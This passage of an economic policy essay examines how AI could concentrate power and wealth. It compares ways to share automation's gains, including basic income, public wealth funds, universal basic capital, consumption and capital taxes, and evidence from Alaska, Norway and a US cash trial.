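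The dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can put heavy pressure on a leading AI company. It also shows why state authority protects people from companies but not from the state. Anthropic's refusal limited what the government could do with AI, and that limit would disappear if companies always obeyed.

Powerful people also have reasons to stop one another because, as 80,000 Hours points out, most of them would lose if a single small group took control. The election spending is a mild example. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White says the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". But rival elites could also make a deal that prevents any one of them from ruling alone and keeps everyone else out.

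In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) says he thinks the United States is badly placed to resist such an outcome. In the 1950s and 1960s, incomes were much more equal, taxes were strongly progressive and the government enforced competition law vigorously. He believes that American institutions of that time would probably have contained most of AI's harmful effects. Today a handful of billionaires already have enormous political influence, and he describes their wealth as both a cause and a result of low taxes on capital and weak regulation.

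His mechanism is plausible, because people who are already rich can buy the machines and lobby against taxing them. But nobody can test what AI would have done in 1955, and although incomes were relatively equal then, that society excluded most Black citizens in the South from voting. Krugman allows that AI could provoke a reaction against oligarchy. The defeats of AI-backed candidates in November are an early sign of this, although opposing a local data centre is much easier than redistributing wealth.

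### Signs of rising or falling concentration

Several things would show which way power was moving.

| What to observe | Concentration rising | Concentration falling |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best model and its nearest rival | Widens, or the same gap in months matters more as progress speeds up | Stays small while progress is steady |
| Largest developer's share of compute in use | Rises well above today's 11 percent or so | Falls as more developers expand |
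| Access to the best models | Only insiders and selected customers for long periods | Public release soon after training |
| Government suppliers | One company that officials cannot replace | Several, with regular practice in switching |
| Control of military AI | Systems answer to one person | Several offices must approve, and courts can inspect |
| Political spending | AI donors unite and their candidates win | Donors oppose one another, or voters reject them |

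On the current evidence, ownership of compute has become more concentrated since 2024, but no leading developer is far ahead of the others, and AI donors are divided. A takeover would depend most on unreleased models and on whose orders a military system would follow. Outsiders know far less about these than about compute, which they can estimate from company accounts and power use.

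## Which arrangements could spread the income and the control?

Some proposals for sharing the gains from automation would give people only an income, while others would also give them some control over the machines that produce it. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control over capital they give people. Gifts from owners give the least, followed by universal basic income, sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds), universal basic capital (income-earning assets for every citizen) and machines that citizens can switch off, which give the most.

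### From gifts to off switches

Under philanthropy, owners give money away because they want to or because other owners expect it. Trammell and Ho imagine robot owners who cooperate only with other owners who make a yearly gift to everyone else, but they know of nobody who proposes relying on this. Donors can also change their terms. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its parent non-profit. In October 2025 it dropped the cap and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26 percent instead. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions for the change, but the public had no vote.

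With a universal basic income, the government pays everyone the same amount out of taxes. People decide how to spend the money, but they can influence the machines only by voting for the politicians who regulate them. A parliament can cut the payment or let inflation erode it, and landlords can take part of it by raising rents where housing is scarce. The payment would keep up with the economy if the law set it as a percentage of GDP. Trammell and Ho note that Musk's phrase "universal high income" might then be a better name if output grew explosively. They also suggest limiting borrowing against future payments, so that nobody could sign away a lifetime of payments.

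Universal basic services would change what people receive without changing who controls the capital. The state would provide food and housing as well as the healthcare and schooling that Nordic countries already offer. A guaranteed flat protects its tenant from rising rents, while a fixed cash payment does not. But people who dislike the flat or the food would have no cash payment to spend on alternatives, and a government could withhold services from its opponents.

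A sovereign wealth fund owns shares for the public and pays out the returns as cash or services. The state can influence companies as a shareholder as well as through laws. But a small stake gives it little influence. In November 2025 Norway's fund, which owned about 1 percent of Tesla, voted against a pay package worth up to $1 trillion for Elon Musk, but more than three quarters of the votes were in favor. A fund large enough to win such votes would give whoever ran it enormous power. Managers can also steal from a fund. US prosecutors say officials and their associates took more than $4.5 billion from the Malaysian state fund 1MDB.

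Universal basic capital puts shares in citizens' own names, so they receive dividends and can vote at shareholder meetings. The United States has a very small version, which invests $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 7 percent a year, that would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday.

Citizens can lose such shares by selling them. Russia gave almost all its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many quickly sold theirs for very little. The vouchers did not produce a nation of shareholders, although later auctions of the largest companies did more to create the oligarchs. Shareholders can also own most of a company without controlling it. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta but controls about 61 percent of the votes, because his shares carry extra votes.

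A government could instead pay people cash and let them buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might not. People used to living on wages might save too little, large funds can invest more cheaply than individuals, and concentrated ownership may harm everyone. Individual sellers have little reason to prevent that concentration, because someone who sells a voting share keeps the whole price, while other people bear most of the harm if the buyer becomes too powerful.

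In the arrangement with the most control, each citizen would own some equipment and have a device to shut it down or even destroy it. This would restore something like the power to strike. Trammell and Ho present it mainly to show how far control could go, and they warn of immense risks. If one person's switch could stop a power grid, any extortionist or hacker could hold the country to ransom, but a switch that stopped only one robot among billions would go unnoticed. A workable system would probably require thousands of people to act together, and owners could still undermine it by building new machines without switches.

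### How much could everyone receive?

US GDP was about $90,000 per person in 2025. The median income of Americans who had any income was about $45,000 in 2024, according to the Census Bureau. The table shows what different shares of GDP could pay, in today's prices and with no change in population.

| | Today's economy | Economy ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | $90,000 | $900,000 |
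| Yearly payment to each person from 10 percent of GDP | $9,000 | $90,000 |
| Share of GDP needed to pay everyone $45,000 | 50 percent | 5 percent |
| Share needed to pay only adults $45,000 | 39 percent | 3.9 percent |

A payment of $9,000 per person is less than three fifths of the official US poverty line for someone living alone, though a family of four would receive $36,000, slightly more than the poverty line for a family that size. Paying everyone the median income today would cost about twice what all levels of US government collect in taxes.

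If output rose tenfold, the same income would take only a twentieth of it. Recipients could buy as many machine-made goods as a typical American can now, and probably more if those goods got cheaper. But they would have a twentieth of the average income, so richer people would easily outbid them for a house in a popular place.

### Taxes without wages

Governments in rich countries now depend heavily on taxing work. If wages are 60 percent of national income, a 30 percent tax on them raises 18 percent of national income. If wages fall to 5 percent, the same tax raises 1.5 percent, and even a 100 percent tax could raise no more than 5 percent.

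Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, describe how the main source of revenue would change.

| Stage | Main tax | Supporting taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Current economy | Wages | Consumption and capital income |
| Machines do most work, but people still do most of the consuming | Consumption | Capital income |
| AGI systems produce most value and absorb more and more of it themselves | Capital | None of the other two |

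They favour consumption taxes in the middle stage because these fall on existing wealth as well as wages. Without the tax, someone with $100,000 in savings who will earn another $400,000 could buy $500,000 worth of goods. A 25 percent tax added to all prices cuts that to $400,000 worth, the same as if the state had taken a fifth of both the savings and the wages. The tax takes the same fraction whether people spend now or in twenty years, so it does not discourage saving.

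Americans' consumption is about 70 percent of GDP, so raising 10 percent of GDP from it would require a tax of about 17 percent on pre-tax prices, which is less than most European countries already charge. Recipients would pay the tax too, so a $9,000 payment would buy about a seventh less. Consumption taxes are much better at sharing income than at sharing power, because an owner who reinvested everything would pay almost nothing while gaining control of more and more machines.

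The shift from taxing wages to taxing consumption could begin while most people still have jobs. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, assumes that workers' long-run share of consumption roughly equals their share of income. If that share were 45 percent, moving a dollar of tax from wages to consumption would save workers 55 cents. Moving taxes worth 5 percent of GDP would save them 2.75 percent of GDP without raising total taxes. People who had already lost their jobs would pay more, so they would still need direct help.

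Korinek and Lockwood also distinguish the normal return on capital, which investors need before they will invest, from rents, anything they earn above that. A tax on rents, including those from land, need not reduce investment. A tax on every robot or chip would reduce it, so Korinek and Lockwood would avoid such taxes in the middle stage. A tax on AI services in that stage should apply only to final consumers, because otherwise firms would pay it on the tools they use to make other things.

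In the AGI stage, AI systems might reinvest so much that human consumption becomes too small a tax base. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AGI capital to harvesting a growing forest, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4 percent.

The result can be derived in a few steps if each percentage rise in consumption is equally valuable to people. Suppose AGI capital grows at a rate r before tax, the government takes a fraction τ (tau) of the stock each year for people to consume, and people discount the future at a rate ρ (here the discount rate). Raising τ by 1 percent of itself has two effects:

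- Consumption is 1 percent higher from the start, which is worth 0.01 / ρ over all future years.
- The capital grows more slowly by 0.01 × τ a year, which costs 0.01 × τ / ρ².

The gain equals the loss when τ = ρ. The growth rate r drops out, so the best tax is 4 percent of the stock however fast machines multiply. If the capital earned 30 percent, the tax would take about an eighth of its income and the stock would still grow by 26 percent a year. A more patient society would choose a lower tax, which would benefit later generations but leave less for poor people alive now.

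Taxes on AI profits might cover a modest payment fairly early. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates that, assuming no new jobs appear, AI profits could pay for a basic income worth 11 percent of GDP without new taxes once AI was five to six times as productive as existing automation. But no statistical office measures AI's productivity this way, so it would be hard to know when an economy had reached the threshold.

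### Companies that can leave

A country that taxes AI profits heavily may lose the companies that earn them. Suppose a company makes $100 million a year and could move to a country with a 15 percent tax, and moving would cost it the equivalent of $5 million a year. It would keep $80 million a year after moving, so it would have a reason to leave if its home country taxed it at more than 20 percent. If both countries charged 30 percent, it would gain nothing by moving.

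This is the case for international agreement, which governments have partly attempted. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories backed a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinationals. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt American companies from its main provisions after pressure from Washington. The countries with the most AI companies stand to gain the most revenue from such agreements, but also to lose the most if their companies become less competitive.

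Taxes on land and consumption need less cooperation between countries, because land cannot move and a consumption tax depends on where the buyer lives. Trammell and Ho point out that shareholders keep their dividends wherever a company moves, which is an advantage of public funds and universal basic capital over a basic income funded by corporate taxes.

Poor countries would gain little from taxing or sharing out domestic capital if foreigners owned the machines. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, observe that profits going to foreign owners have the same effect on a country's population as profits kept by an autonomous AI. A poor country in this position would need shares in foreign companies or transfers from abroad. An agreement among rich countries on minimum tax rates would protect their revenue but would not, by itself,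 send any of it to poorer ones.

### Evidence from Alaska, Norway and a cash trial

Alaska's oil dividend paid almost every resident $1,000 in 2025, a ninth of what 10 percent of US GDP would provide per person if it were shared equally. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2018), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had followed a similar path before the payments began. They found no overall effect on employment, although the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some Alaskans may have worked less while spending from the dividend created jobs for others.

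Since 2017 Norway's governments have aimed to spend about 3 percent of the country's fund a year, the return they expect after inflation. The fund holds more than $300,000 per person, so that comes to over $9,000 each, about a tenth of US GDP per person. An American fund that paid everyone $9,000 at the same rate would have to hold about $103 trillion, more than three years of GDP. All the companies on the US stock market were worth roughly $70 trillion at the end of 2025. Much higher returns under full automation would allow a smaller fund, but Norway's example shows how much capital a country must own to live partly on the income.

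*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), by Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues, reports the results of a large American trial of cash payments. The researchers randomly chose 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Compared with the control group, recipients worked about 1.3 hours less a week and were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job. Their yearly income, not counting the payments, was about $1,500 lower, or roughly 12 cents less for every dollar they received.

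These results are useful for judging a basic income now, when lost work makes the policy more expensive, but lost work would hardly matter under full automation. None of the three cases tests a world without wages, because recipients could still look for jobs and most of the goods they bought were made by paid workers. The trial also had a fixed end date, and its payments were too few to change local rents. Alaska and Norway have paid for decades, but their economies still needed their voters' work. The evidence can't establish whether people would find a life without paid work satisfying, or whether a government would keep paying citizens who had lost the power to strike.

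### Policies for an uncertain future

Economists are beginning to compare these policies across different degrees of automation. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate eleven of them for Google DeepMind's new institute. They consider welfare, feasibility and durability across scenarios, and how much agency and democratic power each policy gives people. A Google DeepMind research paper, also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 measures, from help with mild disruption to policies for an economy without labour. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. Multiple software agents produced the paper's ratings, so they are closer to structured opinions than to experimental results.

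A negative income tax pays people with low incomes and withdraws the money gradually as they earn more. If the guarantee is $12,000 and the government withdraws 50 cents for each dollar of income, someone with no income receives $12,000, someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000 on top of their earnings, and payments stop once income reaches $24,000. The scheme costs little if AI leaves most jobs intact and expands automatically if wages collapse. It would then work much like a basic income, except that people living on large dividends would receive nothing.

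Growiec and colleagues put more weight on capital. They consider three scenarios, in which AI remains a tool, takes over some essential tasks, or takes over all of them. In the third, hardware is the scarce input because software can be copied almost instantly, so nearly all income goes to the owners of compute and robots. They conclude that the two policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently are universal basic capital and a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and tied to capital income.

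Their reasoning also affects which assets a government should distribute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so shares in AI developers alone might miss much of the income. A fund that also owned chip makers, data centres, power stations and robot factories would be less likely to miss it.

If all income came from capital and the state divided a fraction of it equally, the Gini coefficient for income would fall by the same fraction. Ownership of US public shares has a coefficient of about 0.90. Lowering the income coefficient from there to 0.42, today's level before redistribution, would require the state to divide about 53 percent of capital income equally. Giving everyone equal shares in 53 percent of the capital would have the same effect at first. Inequality would grow again if richer families saved more, so the state would also have to grant shares to new citizens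 and might have to limit sales by older ones.

The DeepMind paper and the survey by Growiec and colleagues agree that the right policy depends on how far automation goes, and both recommend cash payments among other measures. But the DeepMind paper starts from a safety net that suits today's labour market, whereas Growiec and colleagues start from who would own the hardware once there was no labour market. Their survey also measures how equally people share assets and income, but it doesn't model political power. Jacobs and Imas treat power as a separate criterion, which matters because a basic income and voting shares can pay the same amount, but only the shares give people a vote.

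The next table combines these arguments with Korinek and Lockwood's account of taxes.

| Policy | AI remains a tool | AI does some essential work | AI does all essential work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative income tax funded by wage taxes | Affordable | Costs rise as revenue falls | Revenue disappears |
| Basic income funded by consumption taxes | Small or expensive | Workable | Works while people do most of the consuming |
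| Basic income tied to capital income | Small payments | Payments grow | Large payments if the state can still tax owners |
| Universal basic capital | Small dividends | Dividends grow | Large dividends if citizens keep their shares and courts protect them |

No arrangement in the table is best on every measure. A negative income tax would work in all three scenarios if the taxes funding it shifted from wages to consumption and then to capital. Adding a public fund or individual shareholdings would also give people some control. Korinek and Lockwood see such holdings as insurance, because they would pay little if AI fell short of expectations and a great deal if it took over most work.

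### Does ownership have to come first?

The change could come quickly. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the years to 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year, unemployment among cognitive workers approaches 20 percent, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent.

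Tabarrok argues that even the extreme scenario is less alarming than it sounds. GDP would be about a third higher than without AI, so total labour income would be almost the same despite labour's smaller share. Office workers would still lose, and restoring their occupations' lost wages would cost about 9 percent of GDP. He expects some of the adjustment to come from retirement and from young people choosing other careers. He also notes that US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, though that programme was temporary and less than a third of the size needed to restore those wages. Still, he makes a good case that a society could get through the first few years with taxes and benefits alone.

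The argument for moving sooner is that although sharing becomes easier to fund as output grows, people who no longer work or serve as soldiers have less bargaining power to insist on it. In July 2026, a group of economists and AI researchers that included sixteen Nobel laureates called for urgent preparation, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). They asked for research and new policies in general, but did not endorse spreading ownership first.

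A public fund that started now would grow slowly. If the United States put in 1 percent of GDP every year, the fund earned 5 percent a year after inflation, and the economy grew by 2 percent a year, the fund would equal about 27 percent of GDP after twenty years. Paying out 3 percent of the fund each year would then give each person about $730 at today's GDP. The government could move faster by requiring companies to issue new shares to the fund. A company with 90 shares that issued 10 more would give the fund a tenth of its future profits without spending any cash. Existing owners would bear the cost, though, and might move abroad or sue.

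Owning shares would not be enough to protect people, because shares are legal claims that a state can cancel. Argentina took over about $30 billion in private pension accounts in 2008. Shares might still be safer than a basic income, because seizing everyone's shares might frighten rich investors, who depend on the same property laws, while letting a basic income fall behind prices would not threaten anyone else's property.

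Spreading ownership early is therefore a sensible precaution in a democracy but not strictly necessary, because a majority that kept real voting power could still tax the owners later. In an autocracy it may be the only chance, though an autocrat has little reason to offer it. Democracies could also pass a law now that pays out more as automation advances. If the law divided half of any rise in capital's share of income equally among everyone, each person would receive nothing today and almost $9,000 in the extreme scenario. A later parliament could repeal the law, but it would have to take the money from voters who were already receiving it.
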